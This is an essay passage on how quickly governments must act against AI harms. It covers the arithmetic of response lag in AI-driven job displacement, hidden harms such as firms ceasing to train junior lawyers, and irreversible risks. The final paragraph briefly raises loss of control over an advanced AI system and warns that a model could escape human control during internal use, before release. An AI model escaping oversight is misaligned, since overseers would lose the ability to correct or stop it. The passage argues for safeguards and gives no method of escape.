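How fast a harm grows matters as much as how long the response takes. If the harm doubles every *d* months and the response comes *L* months after the harm reaches the trigger level, the harm will have grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). Suppose a government acts nine months after AI has displaced 200,000 workers. By then, AI will have displaced about 340,000 workers if the number doubles every year, or 1.6 million if it doubles every three months.

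To respond by the time 200,000 workers had lost their jobs in the faster case, the government would have to set the trigger at 25,000. But the official estimate of monthly job growth has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so a loss that small would be undetectable in it. Better payroll data would help, as would a benefit system that can pay people within weeks. A government could also act on earlier signs, such as a sudden rise in employers' use of AI to do whole jobs. This would rely on a forecast that job losses will follow, but the forecast would only have to cover the next few months.

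Some harms stay hidden even when they develop slowly. An unemployment trigger would not reveal that law firms had stopped training junior lawyers, and several scheduled reviews might find nothing wrong before experienced lawyers ran short. Insurance does not help clients who can't find a good lawyer. The best defence is to measure training directly, but someone has to suspect the problem early enough to start.

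Correction afterwards is no use against harm that nobody can undo, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an advanced AI system. Sarma and colleagues want security policies to assume the earliest plausible dates, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than testing models too soon. Governments can still base these policies on tests instead of long-range forecasts, but they must decide beforehand which results would make them block a model. They also have to run the tests before a company uses the model internally, because it could escape human control before its release.
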